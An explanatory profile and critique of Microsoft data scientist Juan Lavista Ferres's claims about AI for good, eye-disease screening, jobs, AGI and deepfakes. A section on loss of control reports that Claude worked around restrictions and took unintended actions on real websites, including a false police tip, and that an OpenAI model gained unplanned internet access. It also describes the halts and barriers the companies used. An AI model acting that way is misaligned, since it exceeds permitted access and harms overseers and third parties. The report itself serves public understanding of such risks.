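# Juan Lavista Ferres on the Benefits and Risks of AI

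## The AI for Good Lab and the case for AI where specialists are scarce, 2018 to 2024

Juan M. Lavista Ferres is a computer scientist from Uruguay and Microsoft's chief data scientist. He directs the company's AI for Good Lab, a philanthropic research group that he co-founded in 2018. The lab applies artificial intelligence (AI) to problems that partners bring to it in health, humanitarian action and sustainability. Since the lab published a book about its projects in 2024, he has made a public case for AI in interviews and at the United Nations. He argues that AI does the most good where trained specialists are scarce, and that society can control its dangers as it did those of electricity. His argument about scarcity relies heavily on one project, a phone-based test for an eye disease of premature babies, and readers can check his claims against a published study of that test.

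Most of these projects rely on machine learning. Programmers give a model many labelled examples, called training data, and adjust it until its answers match the labels, rather than writing out rules for recognising a whale call or a diseased retina. A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories, such as "disease" and "no disease". A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which is enough for it to write, translate and answer questions. Lavista Ferres draws examples from both kinds of model.

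### From controlled experiments to infant deaths

Microsoft's profile of Lavista Ferres describes a career spent largely on testing whether programmes and products work. He spent six years at the Inter-American Development Bank in Washington, assessing programmes against poverty and inequality in Latin America and the Caribbean. He joined Microsoft in 2009 to run randomised controlled experiments, in which the company gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. He later led a machine-learning unit at Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

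According to Evans (2024), in *Juan M. Lavista Ferres on the power of AI for good*, his move into charitable work began when a Microsoft colleague who had lost a child to sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) was raising research money through a climb of Kilimanjaro. Lavista Ferres did not want to climb and preferred to help from his desk. He and a group of colleagues analysed a public dataset from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that links birth records to infant deaths and includes tens of thousands of SIDS cases. Their models found new links between SIDS and risk factors in infants. These links are correlations, and birth records alone cannot show what would have prevented the deaths. Still, the work convinced him that the methods could be useful outside a search engine.

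The lab followed in 2018. By spring 2024 it had more than 200 projects, and according to Microsoft's profile it now has over 350, with branches in places including Nairobi and Uruguay. *AI for Good* (2024), by Lavista Ferres and William Weeks, presents about 30 of these projects as case studies for charities and researchers who know their own problem well but not what AI could do about it. "We no longer have excuses," Lavista Ferres wrote in the book's call to action. Weeks, a physician and economist, directs the lab's health research. The book's proceeds go to the American Red Cross.

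### How the lab picks a project

Lavista Ferres's account of how the lab chooses its work is more cautious than that line suggests. In *Episode 476* of unSILOed Podcast, he said the lab first asks whether AI can solve the problem, which is true of only a small portion of problems. It then asks whether the data exist and are good enough, and whether it can get access to them. The lab usually works on data that never leave the partner, and sometimes no data-sharing agreement is possible. Finally, it asks whether it has the right partner. The lab's staff know AI, so a project on pancreatic cancer needs people who know that disease.

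Before the book came out, he told GeekWire that somebody also has to use the model, a condition that many research projects fail to meet. He said a solution on paper is very different from one that works in the field, and the partner must be able to run the model day to day after the lab has built it. His example was the Carter Center, which tracks conflicts around the world from news reports in several languages. Analysts used to read and sort the reports. The lab trained language software on their past work until, by his account, it classified conflicts as well as the experts did, and the Carter Center put it into production.

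The story Lavista Ferres tells most often begins with a model the lab built with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to pick out beluga whale calls in recordings from underwater sensors. The lab showed it to an organisation that was helping people in Syria and collecting evidence of war crimes. Its staff asked, he told Impakter, whether something similar could detect prohibited weapons. It could if the weapon had a distinctive sound, as cluster munitions do. From the point of view of AI, the two were "basically the same problem". The story illustrates why the book consists of examples, since people can recognise their own problem in somebody else's. It is weaker as evidence of benefit, because neither Impakter nor GeekWire gives an error rate for the munitions detector or names a case in which its output served as proof.

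### Screening premature babies by phone

When Impakter asked Lavista Ferres for a favourite project, he chose retinopathy of prematurity (ROP), a disease in which the blood vessels of a premature baby's retina grow abnormally and can detach it. Doctors can usually prevent blindness if they find and treat the disease in time, mostly with lasers and drugs. *Telemedicine in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a 2026 review, cites estimates that 184,700 babies had some stage of ROP in 2010, of whom 53,800 needed treatment and about 20,000 became blind or severely visually impaired.

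He told Impakter that the disease "didn't exist a few decades ago". That is wrong, since doctors have known for almost 80 years that it can blind premature babies (Gilbert and Blencowe, 2017, *Retinopathy of prematurity*). But his remark reflects a real trend. Better neonatal care in middle-income and poor countries saves many babies who would once have died, often in hospitals where nobody checks their eyes.

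His strongest claim is that because there are too few children's eye doctors to examine all the babies at risk, and a phone with AI can do the screening, "AI is not just a solution, but the only solution we have." He repeated this almost word for word in a 2025 interview at the UN, GZERO Media's *Using AI to diagnose patients with a smartphone but no healthcare access*, which was presented in partnership with Microsoft. He told Semafor in 2024 that the model can diagnose ROP "as well as an ophthalmologist".

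The tool began outside the lab. In 2019 specialists from Mexico, Colombia and Argentina set out to build it, led by a retina surgeon at a Mexican blindness-prevention charity. Microsoft gave them free use of its cloud. According to the announcement, the early version was 85 percent effective, compared with 60 percent for humans.

The full test was published six years later in *AI-Enabled Screening for Retinopathy of Prematurity in Low-Resource Settings* (Ortiz, Patiño and colleagues, 2025), with Lavista Ferres as the last author. The study enrolled 512 premature babies in Argentina and Mexico between 2020 and 2023, of whom 151 had ROP. An examiner dilates the baby's pupils, holds a magnifying lens over the eye and films through it with a phone mounted on a headband. Software then searches each frame for a circle of the lens's known size, crops the frame to that circle and keeps the clearest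 pictures of the retina. A second model, an 18-layer neural network, gives each picture a probability of disease. The equipment costs about $1,000, roughly a hundredth of the price of a hospital's retinal camera.

Ortiz and colleagues trained the model to treat a missed case as a worse error than a false alarm, which is the right priority when a miss may lead to blindness. They then compared it with three paediatric ophthalmologists on videos of 50 babies. The model's sensitivity, the share of sick babies it caught, was 93.3 percent, against 73.3 percent for the doctors' consensus. Its specificity, the share of healthy babies it correctly cleared, was 55.2 percent, against 75.9 percent for the doctors. Its overall accuracy was also lower, at 66.7 percent against 76.7 percent, which is the opposite of the result in Microsoft's early announcement.

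Even the model's lead in sensitivity is less certain than it looks. The percentages fit 14 and 11 babies out of 15, so the lead appears to rest on three babies. Ortiz and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 86.4 to 100 percent for the model, but an interval that narrow corresponds to a sample of all 50 babies, and only the sick ones count towards sensitivity. The doctors were also at a disadvantage, because they judged up to three still pictures per baby, shuffled and shown one at a time, whereas in a clinic they would examine the eye itself. The study took as correct what three paediatric ophthalmologists had concluded from the whole video. This comparison cannot show that the model matches a specialist doing a normal examination, which is what "as well as an ophthalmologist" suggests.

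The tool might reduce the number of babies specialists have to examine. If it screened 1,000 babies with the same rate of disease as in the study and performed as it did on the 50, it would refer about 590 to a specialist, more than half of them healthy. It would clear about 410, including about 20 who had some stage of ROP. Specialists would be spared roughly two examinations in five, which would help where they are overrun but falls well short of Lavista Ferres's picture of doctors who see only the babies with disease. Low specificity is common in tools of this kind. In *Efficacy of smartphone-based telescreening for retinopathy of prematurity*, another phone-based system caught every case that needed treatment but correctly cleared only 58.6 percent of the rest. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, a 2026 review, reports that human graders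 reached 83.5 percent specificity at the same sensitivity.

Ortiz and colleagues report a diagnostic study, not a routine service, and there seems to be no public account of such a service since. The project Lavista Ferres cites most has therefore not yet met the lab's own standard, which is that somebody uses the model in practice.

### Is the shortage in the total or on the map?

Lavista Ferres supported the word "only" with a calculation he gave Impakter. The world has 200,000 ophthalmologists, of whom 10,000 specialise in children, and millions of babies need screening each year. Even if those 10,000 were spread perfectly evenly and worked "24/7, 365 days a year", he said, there would not be enough of them.

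Both of his headcounts are doubtful. Resnikoff and colleagues estimated that there were 275,551 ophthalmologists worldwide in 2023, a fifth more than in 2015, according to the International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness's *Global eye care workforce 2023 estimates released*. There may be no reliable count of pediatric ophthalmologists. According to *Workforce challenges to implementation of myopia management in Europe*, they are often impossible to count even in Europe, because countries keep no register of subspecialties and do not all train people in this one.

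Assuming his figure of 10,000 is right, the workload depends on how many babies need screening and how often. *Epidemiology of retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) in Northwest China* gives 14.38 million premature births a year worldwide. That is a ceiling, far above the number of babies who need screening, because a birth counts as premature before 37 weeks and most guidelines call for screening only before 32 weeks or at a birth weight of 1,500 grams or less. *Severe ROP rate and assessment of the burden of ROP screening* reports that doctors at a public hospital in Lahore examined each screened baby 2.4 times on average. Estimates for Rio de Janeiro in *Cost–Utility Analysis of Wide-Field Imaging as an Auxiliary Technology* work out at 3.3 examinations per baby. The table assumes 240 working days a year and uses an illustrative figure of 3 million babies.

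| Babies screened per year | Examinations per baby | Examinations per specialist per year | Per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (illustration) | 4 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 3 million (illustration) | 2.4 (Lahore) | 720 | 3 |
| 14.38 million (every premature birth) | 3.3 (Rio de Janeiro) | about 4,750 | 20 |

Five examinations a day is possible, though a burden for doctors who have other patients. Twenty a day would take up most of their working time. Weekly checks, which Ortiz and colleagues describe as the US practice, would raise all of these numbers. Still, his literal claim is wrong even at the upper bound, because specialists who worked around the clock would have nearly two hours for each examination.

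Ophthalmologists are unevenly distributed across countries. Half of those in the 156 nations that Resnikoff and colleagues surveyed work in six countries, and seven Pacific island nations reported none, according to Insight News' *Study*. *French public care in ophthalmology* cites densities of 3.7 per million people in poor countries and 76.2 in rich ones. The distribution is also uneven within countries. Mexico had 4,213 registered ophthalmologists in 2024, and *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* places 31.5 percent of them in Mexico City. Ortiz and colleagues note that 90 percent of US counties have no paediatric ophthalmologist. Lavista Ferres was right to call an even spread impossible.

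Only a machine could make up for a hopeless shortage of specialists, but if the problem is their distance from patients, anything that gets the picture to a doctor will help. Telemedicine has been doing this without relying mainly on AI. Ophthalmology Times' *Scaling telemedicine-based screening for retinopathy of prematurity in sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) describes Zero Blind Babies, a programme in Ghana, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Syria that photographs retinas on site for remote review. It screens 400 babies a week at $56 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health). The doctors in Lahore concluded that public hospitals could set up effective screening with the resources they already have.

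Some of the obstacles lie outside screening. About 11 percent of the eligible babies in Lahore went home and never came back for an examination, and better image analysis would not have brought them back. A baby whom the phone flags still needs treatment from the same rare specialists, within 48 hours under US guidance. Screening can therefore reduce the number of untreated babies only where a specialist is within reach. *Limitations in ROP Programs in 32 Neonatal Intensive Care Units* cites an estimate that about half of the babies worldwide who developed sight-threatening ROP in 2010 went untreated.

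AI also works well with telemedicine, and the first service of this kind to reach the news combined the two. *World First*, from the eye-care charity Orbis, announces AI-supported screening of premature babies at a hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, with software from the company Siloam Vision. Provincial doctors learn to photograph the retina with a camera attached to a phone and send the pictures to the capital, where the software helps ophthalmologists decide which cases to take first. Sherwin (2026), in *Protecting Vision to Advance Maternal, Newborn and Child Health*, presents the programme as a response to a new problem that has arisen because more premature babies now survive. Staff have carried out hundreds of examinations, but Orbis has not published how many children kept their sight because of the programme. It would be odd for Orbis to call the service a world first if Microsoft's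 tool had already been in regular use elsewhere. The Mongolian programme supports a more modest version of Lavista Ferres's argument, that AI can help a country's existing specialists care for more patients.

### Chatbots and the four billion without a doctor

He makes the same argument for medicine in general. He says about four billion people have no access to a doctor, and that language models could answer questions and do basic screening so that existing doctors can see more patients. His evidence is a single paper. In *Their capacity to emulate human language and thought is immensely powerful*, an excerpt from the book, Lavista Ferres and Weeks write that John Ayers and colleagues compared physicians with GPT-4 in 2023 and found the model more accurate and more empathetic. Lavista Ferres cited the same finding to Tonie Marie Gordon of *Nonprofit Quarterly*, introducing it as a study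 "we did".

The paper, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, differs from this on two points. In December 2022, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum where physicians reply. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5; OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March. Health professionals compared the chatbot's answers with the physicians' without knowing which was which, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6 percent of their evaluations. They rated the quality of the information and the empathy but did not score accuracy separately, so a fluent, thorough answer could get a high quality rating despite containing a mistake.

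The mistake about the model doesn't hurt his argument, since a weaker system produced the result. The mistake about accuracy matters more, because a patient with no doctor to check the answer would depend on its being accurate. Physicians typing free replies on a forum are also a lenient benchmark for medical care. Lavista Ferres was careful about recommending actual use. According to the excerpt, nobody had yet used such models in real medical consultations, and he told Gordon that the technology might not be ready for the public.

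### The Amazon and the power bill

In conservation, ecologists are scarce and the territory is enormous. Project Guacamaya, which the lab supports in the Amazon, uses AI to spot deforestation and to identify animals from images and sound recordings. In its profile of Lavista Ferres, Microsoft says scientists can protect biodiversity "faster than ever before", but it gives no figure for forest saved, clearing stopped or species counted. Such figures can be obtained. The World Resources Institute (WRI) compared communities in Peru that used near-real-time alerts of tree loss with similar communities that kept their old methods, and found that deforestation in the first group's territories fell by 52 percent. That is encouraging for any project that quickly warns people on the ground, but it doesn't show how well Guacamaya does so.

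Another objection to environmental projects, which largely doesn't apply to an eye test, is that AI itself uses a great deal of power. WRI, which builds its own AI tools, cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that a typical AI data centre consumes as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest ones under construction will consume 20 times as much. WRI expects peak demand in the United States to rise by 128 gigawatts by 2029, in large part because of data centres, and reports that electricity prices and water shortages are already rising in many places.

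Lavista Ferres's published 2024 interviews with Impakter, Semafor and Gordon do not address AI's energy use and emissions. His colleagues discussed them in *Can we AI our way to a more sustainable world?* (2026), a Microsoft Research podcast episode that considers data centres' emissions alongside efficiency gains and AI's possible uses in electrification, materials and food. The lab's own methods offer a partial answer. The network used to analyse the babies' retinas is tiny compared with a language model, and Lavista Ferres told Semafor that many of the lab's problems can still be solved with techniques from before ChatGPT and that people will be running such classifiers in 15 or 20 years. A small model that detects animal sounds in a forest uses negligible energy. The objection is much stronger against the chatbots that he hopes will advise billions of people, and against Microsoft, which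 funds the lab and whose business depends on building more data centres.

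## His answers to fears about advanced AI and jobs, 2024 to 2026

Nearly everything Lavista Ferres recommends uses AI that already exists, and he prefers to discuss that AI rather than more advanced systems. In March 2024, a Semafor interviewer asked him whether superintelligent, general-purpose models would be helping to solve the world's problems in five years, and added that some people call such models AGI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Lavista Ferres replied, "I usually try to stay away from the AGI conversation."

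He said that people define AGI through tests, and he did not find the tests helpful. To pass the Turing test, a machine has to convince a person in a written conversation that it is human, and he expected many language models to pass. In the "IKEA test", a robot has to go to somebody's house, open a box and assemble the furniture inside. He said he would fail it himself. He wanted to talk about problems that people can solve with the technology they have.

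He has a point about the tests, but how dangerous a system is depends on what it can do and whether its operators can stop it. A model without hands fails the IKEA test but could still do a lot of damage through a computer. Semafor had asked about benefits, so he was declining to speculate about AI's promise, and his reply doesn't indicate how dangerous he thinks a superintelligent system would be. He also accepted part of the premise. Models had become "much more general", he said, because engineers used to train a separate model for each task, whereas a large language model can often do a task without being given any examples.

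### The step he did not expect

He made one forecast in that interview, that models would keep improving, "but I don't expect another big step function." He used the term, which in mathematics describes a quantity that stays level and then jumps, for the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. He also admitted that ten years earlier he would not have expected language models to get so far so fast.

He said another step came 21 months later, in December 2025, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI began to let developers program in English, Spanish or Mandarin. In May 2026, on the podcast of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, he called this "a very similar moment" to ChatGPT's but did not mention his forecast (Tools and Weapons, *Special Edition*, 2026). He said he no longer needed to write code in Python or C himself, and that in six months people had created more projects on GitHub, Microsoft's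 site for storing and sharing code, than in almost the whole of its first ten years.

AI advanced just as quickly in mathematics. In March 2024, language models still had trouble with competition problems for school pupils. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

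One could defend the forecast by arguing that progress was fast but continuous. Steady improvement can look sudden when a model becomes good enough to be useful. Suppose a coding task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about 12 percent of these tasks, and one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 82 percent. A developer who tried both would think the models' ability had jumped, even if each release in between had improved only a little.

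That is a plausible account of December 2025, but it fits November 2022 just as well. The model behind ChatGPT was a refined version of one that OpenAI had released in 2020, and much of what struck the public was the free chat window. Lavista Ferres compared the change in coding to ChatGPT, so if ChatGPT counts as a step, the change in coding does too. If neither counts, he had no first step to contrast with the future. By the standard he used in 2024, the forecast was wrong. This matters for his views on risk, because they depend on society having enough time to adapt.

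### Alternating current and the case for optimism

Lavista Ferres's main argument about danger starts from the premise that any technology "can be used as a tool and as a weapon", as he told Impakter. He told GeekWire that society has a responsibility to maximise its use as a tool and minimise its use as a weapon. Smith had used the same pair of words as the title of a 2019 book, and later of the podcast.

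Lavista Ferres cites the war of the currents in the late 19th century to show that society can reduce a technology's dangers without giving it up. Cities needed alternating current because power companies could send it over long distances, which they could not yet do with direct current, but it could also kill people. Society made it safer, and today hardly anyone asks whether it is too risky to have at home. He told Impakter that the risk is still not zero but is low enough to live with. In his view, people have reduced the risks of every other technology in the same way, and AI "is just one more". He called himself "eternally optimistic" and said, "Society always does the right thing, even if sometimes it takes some time."

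The published interview mistakenly describes Thomas Edison as "the biggest promoter of alternative current" and, in the same sentence, as very much against it. Edison backed direct current, and his rival George Westinghouse promoted alternating current. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on Edison being right about the danger and wrong to think that nobody could control it.

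Lavista Ferres does not say how people brought the dangers of electricity under control. In the United States, fire insurers did much of the early work, because they paid for fire damage. They sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The next year he used insurers' money to found a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories and still certifies appliances. In 1897 a group that included insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for safe wiring. States and cities later wrote the code into law and sent inspectors to enforce it. Manufacturers and electricians added fuses, circuit breakers and earthing. Around 1970, almost 90 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, the code began to require, in some places, a device that cuts the power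 within a fraction of a second when current leaks, for instance through a person's body.

This history supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Electricity became safe because somebody with money at stake paid for independent tests, and because governments then made good practice compulsory. Where those conditions are missing, "some time" can be very long. Companies began to sell leaded petrol in 1923, and workers who made it were dying of lead poisoning by the following year. The last country to sell it for cars didn't stop until 2021, after nearly a century of poisoning.

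### Where the comparison with electricity fails

"Weapon" is a good word for misuse, in which a person chooses to do harm, as with deepfakes today. Alternating current is a good model for accidents, in which nobody intends harm and the danger follows from known physical laws. Neither comparison covers loss of control, the risk that advanced AI systems act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Electric current does not pursue a goal, so it does not look for a way around a wire's insulation.

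AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out a series of actions, sometimes do something like that. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

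OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers. A central system can cut off a computing job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

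Neither case was a full loss of control, because both companies were able to stop what was happening. But electrical safety engineers have never had to plan for a current that gets around their restrictions.

Lavista Ferres has not responded publicly to these incidents. A good reply on his behalf would start from his remark on unSILOed Podcast that the chance of a software project having no bugs is zero, so an organisation has to look for problems actively and be "really fast in solving them". OpenAI found a problem, stopped work and changed its procedures within weeks, whereas electrical safety took decades. Cutting off the internet is like insulation and the halt order is like a circuit breaker, and neither requires the model to have good intentions. He could add that companies are also starting to build shared institutions. In November 2026, Microsoft and organisations from several sectors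 announced an AI transparency initiative meant to strengthen businesses' trust in models (Microsoft, 2026). Aristegui Noticias' *Microsoft lanza una iniciativa para la transparencia y verificabilidad de la IA* (2026) reported that the initiative's backers see an urgent need for standards that let people examine what AI does and control its limits.

This reply is probably right that accidents will teach AI companies a great deal, but it depends on the companies noticing the accidents promptly. In one of Anthropic's cases, from July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Testing is also harder than it was for appliances. A laboratory can test one toaster and assume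 that the next thousand will behave the same way, but each new AI model has new abilities, and a barrier that held the last one may fail with the next. In both cases, the company also investigated itself and chose its own remedy, whereas the insurers' laboratory was independent of the firms whose products it tested.

The most important difference between electricity and AI is how bad the first serious failure could be. Electricity killed people a few at a time, and inspectors could learn from each death before the next. If a much more capable AI system escaped its operators' control, there might be no chance to revise the rules afterwards. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the incidents of 2026 did not come close to that. The history of electricity is still a reason to build testing bodies and enforceable rules for AI, but it gives much less reason to be confident that they will be ready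 in time.

### Regulation, open models and loss of control

Lavista Ferres told Impakter and GeekWire that society must "work together", but he did not say whether he meant laws, independent testers or company promises. He seems to have published no view on AI regulation or loss of control in 2025 or 2026. His two podcast conversations with Smith in 2026 cover how many people use AI and what they use it for. The Spanish-language press adds nothing further on his views about these risks. When Microsoft opened an AI laboratory in Uruguay, Monitoreamos' *Microsoft inaugura en Uruguay su cuarto laboratorio de IA* quoted him as hoping that the laboratory would be a beacon of innovation and that Uruguay could overtake the world's leaders in AI.

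He comes closest to the subject when discussing open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The notes to his unSILOed episode list the ethical concerns of open access among the topics he covered but don't give his position. In Tools and Weapons' *Special Edition* (January 2026), he described the Chinese model DeepSeek as having open weights, though not necessarily open source code, and as free to use without a credit card. He called it the revelation of the year and did not discuss whether releasing such models is safe. His argument from electricity would need to address that question because, unlike the maker of a dangerous appliance, a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

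His job may partly explain his silence. On Microsoft's policy blog, Natasha Crampton, who is in charge of responsible AI, wrote the 2026 post on that subject, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer, wrote the one on biosecurity. Lavista Ferres wrote about AI adoption and education. He may have said more in talks or on social media, and the lack of published statements is not evidence of what he privately thinks.

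### Will AI replace the people it helps?

He has been much more forthcoming about jobs. When Semafor asked about resistance from doctors, he said that the lab was not trying to replace them and wanted to help them find what they could not find alone. He told Impakter that the phone-based eye test would do the screening and leave the surgery to ophthalmologists. This argument is convincing where specialists are scarce, because doctors who have more patients than they can see have little to fear from a machine that saves time. It doesn't necessarily apply to occupations with plenty of workers.

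Software development is such an occupation, and he has made a separate argument about it. In *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, a Microsoft post from May 2026, he wrote that AI coding may be increasing demand for developers, "at least for now". The United States employed about 2.2 million developers in 2025, a record and 8.5 percent more than in 2024. In March 2026 the number was about 4 percent higher than in March 2025. Developers worldwide also put code changes online 78 percent more often than a year earlier.

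The argument depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI doubles what a developer can produce and the price of software falls by half. The industry then needs 50 percent more developers if customers want three times as much software, but 25 percent fewer if they want only one and a half times as much. Lavista Ferres believes that demand for software is elastic, meaning that the quantity sold grows by a larger proportion than the price falls. He told Tools and Weapons that programmers had become more productive before, when they moved from assembly language to Fortran and COBOL, and that their numbers grew each time. In farming, he said, higher productivity meant fewer jobs because the amount of land was more or less fixed.

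Smith offered the washing machine as another example of rising demand. A load of laundry used to take about six hours of work and eventually took about 30 minutes, he said, and people then washed roughly three times as much. On those figures, total work still fell by three quarters, from six hours to an hour and a half, because productivity had risen twelvefold. Whether developers will do better than people who washed clothes for a living depends on how fast demand for software grows relative to productivity. Earlier programming languages may be a poor guide to this, because a programmer who switched to Fortran still had to write the whole program, while an AI agent can write much of it alone.

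The employment figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Lavista Ferres says the big change in AI coding came in December 2025, so almost all of the 8.5 percent growth happened before it. Only the March figure includes any of the period since, and it shows slower growth. Neither figure measures how many developers companies would have hired without AI, and the boom in AI investment has itself created work for developers. His post appropriately cautions that it is too early to know the full effect, and he told Smith that nobody knows what the next five years will bring. Microsoft has an interest in the hopeful reading because it sells GitHub Copilot, one of the main AI coding tools.

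He is bolder about the longer term. He expects most people to become software developers, because lawyers, architects and accountants will all instruct computers in plain English, much as Windows and Excel once brought computing to non-specialists. That may well happen, but he uses "developer" to mean anyone who can tell a computer to automate something, and a world full of such developers could have fewer people who earn a living writing software.

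Later data on office work in general are less encouraging. Axios (November 2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers point to AI as a possible cause. Fortune (December 2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that companies had attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman Sachs believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. The bank estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI is also creating jobs, though mostly for different people.

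None of these figures is specific to software developers, so they do not refute his post. Microsoft's numbers are more relevant. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rose 18% as Fiscal 2026 Workforce Fell by 5,000* (2026), the company had about 223,000 employees in June 2026, after its first annual decline in a decade. Its research and development staff was about 4,000 below its 2024 peak, and Microsoft cut roughly 4,800 more jobs company-wide in July. The cuts could have many causes. Smith had told Lavista Ferres in May that software jobs were moving from the largest companies to smaller ones and to other industries. If Smith is right, the profession could be growing even as Microsoft shrinks.

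The shortfall that Burning Glass and RAISE US found comes from people whom companies never hired rather than from layoffs, so the number of experienced developers could hold up for years while young people starting out struggle to get in. Students seem to have noticed. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Lavista Ferres has written a book on how to prepare this generation, *Degrees of Change*. In *Exploring what AI means for education and the next generation*, Microsoft advises universities to teach AI skills, keep teaching critical thinking and communication, and do both faster.

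## Deepfakes and disinformation, 2024 to 2026

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to pass as real. Deepfakes are a clear example of what Lavista Ferres means when he says that people can use a technology as a weapon. His lab began studying them after working with Princeton University researchers on the older problem of how people end up reading false information online.

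He told Gordon that once people land on a website with disinformation, its links lead them to other such sites and so into "rabbit holes". But *Using website referrals to identify unreliable content rabbit holes* (Greene, Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, found that moves from one unreliable site to another were relatively rare. The study followed a month of clicks among more than 1,000 sites that the company NewsGuard had rated for reliability, using data from Microsoft Edge users who had agreed to share it. On the median unreliable site, 98 percent of incoming clicks came from another page of the same site, compared with 75 percent on the median reliable one.

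The typical rabbit hole is therefore a single site that is good at keeping its readers, probably because it earns money from advertisements. Cutting the links between such sites would have little effect. Many readers also seem to arrive on purpose. *Current Engagement With Unreliable Sites From Web Search Driven by Navigational Search* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024), a second study by the team, attributes visits from search engines to navigational search, in which people look for a site they already have in mind.

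### Can people spot an AI image?

The lab's best-known work on deepfakes began with the 2024 elections. Microsoft was running a campaign against the deceptive use of AI in elections, and the lab contributed an online game called "Real or Not" to show people how hard fakes are to spot. Each player saw 15 pictures, one at a time, and judged whether each was real or made by AI. The game drew the pictures at random from about 350 real photographs and 700 AI images.

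*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), with Lavista Ferres as last author, analysed the games people completed between 1 and 8 August 2024. About 12,500 players made roughly 287,000 judgements and got 62 percent right, while random guessing would get 50 percent right.

About two thirds of the pictures players saw were AI images, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 68 percent, better than the average player. Players did not know the mix, and they had some ability to tell AI images from real photographs. They labeled 63 percent of the AI images as AI, compared with about 40 percent of the real ones.

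The three pictures that fooled people most were all real. Only 12.6 percent of players correctly judged the most misleading one, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan from the US national archives. It has unusual light and colours, and a fast shutter has frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. Players were best at judging pictures of people and worst at landscapes, both natural and urban. They did worse than chance on fake faces from an older type of generator, which look like amateur snapshots, and on inpainted images, which are real photographs in which AI has replaced one part. Roca and colleagues suspect that people have learned to recognise the polished studio look of popular image generators and miss fakes that lack it.

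The lab was developing a detector that correctly identified more than 95 percent of both real and AI-generated images, with similar results for every kind of picture. It did far better than the players, but nobody in the test was trying to fool it.

The players were volunteers, and people who choose to play and finish a game about spotting fakes may be better at it than the public. They also knew to expect fakes, unlike someone scrolling through a news feed. But the players saw only the picture, without the source and caption that a news reader can check. ConnectSafely's *AI or Not?* reports a much lower score of 38 percent from a survey that used the quiz. This may be a mistake, since it is well below what guessing would give and is exactly the share that the volunteers got wrong.

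Other experiments suggest that accuracy depends heavily on which images people see. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) recognised 76 percent of AI images and 74 percent of real ones. Pavão picked 120 difficult images for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), and the 165 users averaged 54 percent. The lab had tried to mix easy and hard images, so its 62 percent applies to the typical output of generators in mid-2024. Roca and colleagues expected people to do worse with images from newer generators.

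### A test for the detectors

In July 2025, Lavista Ferres announced a collection of files for testing deepfake detectors that the lab had built with Northwestern University and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence. He wrote on LinkedIn that it was "designed to support robust, real-world evaluation of multimodal detection tools", meaning tools that handle more than one of images, video and sound, and he asked other researchers to help keep it up to date (Biometric Update's *New Microsoft benchmark for evaluating deepfake detection prioritizes breadth*). This seems to be his most direct public statement on deepfakes, and it is about how to test detection tools rather than how deepfakes affect society.

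Older test collections held huge numbers of fakes from a few generators. They are poor tests now because each generator leaves its own faint traces, and a detector that has learned one set may miss another. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection with a few samples from as many generators as possible. The audio set has 250 clips from each of 40 methods of producing artificial speech, plus three altered versions of every clip to imitate attempts to evade detection, for a total of 40,000. The collection also has 250 images from each of 43 generators and 270 short videos.

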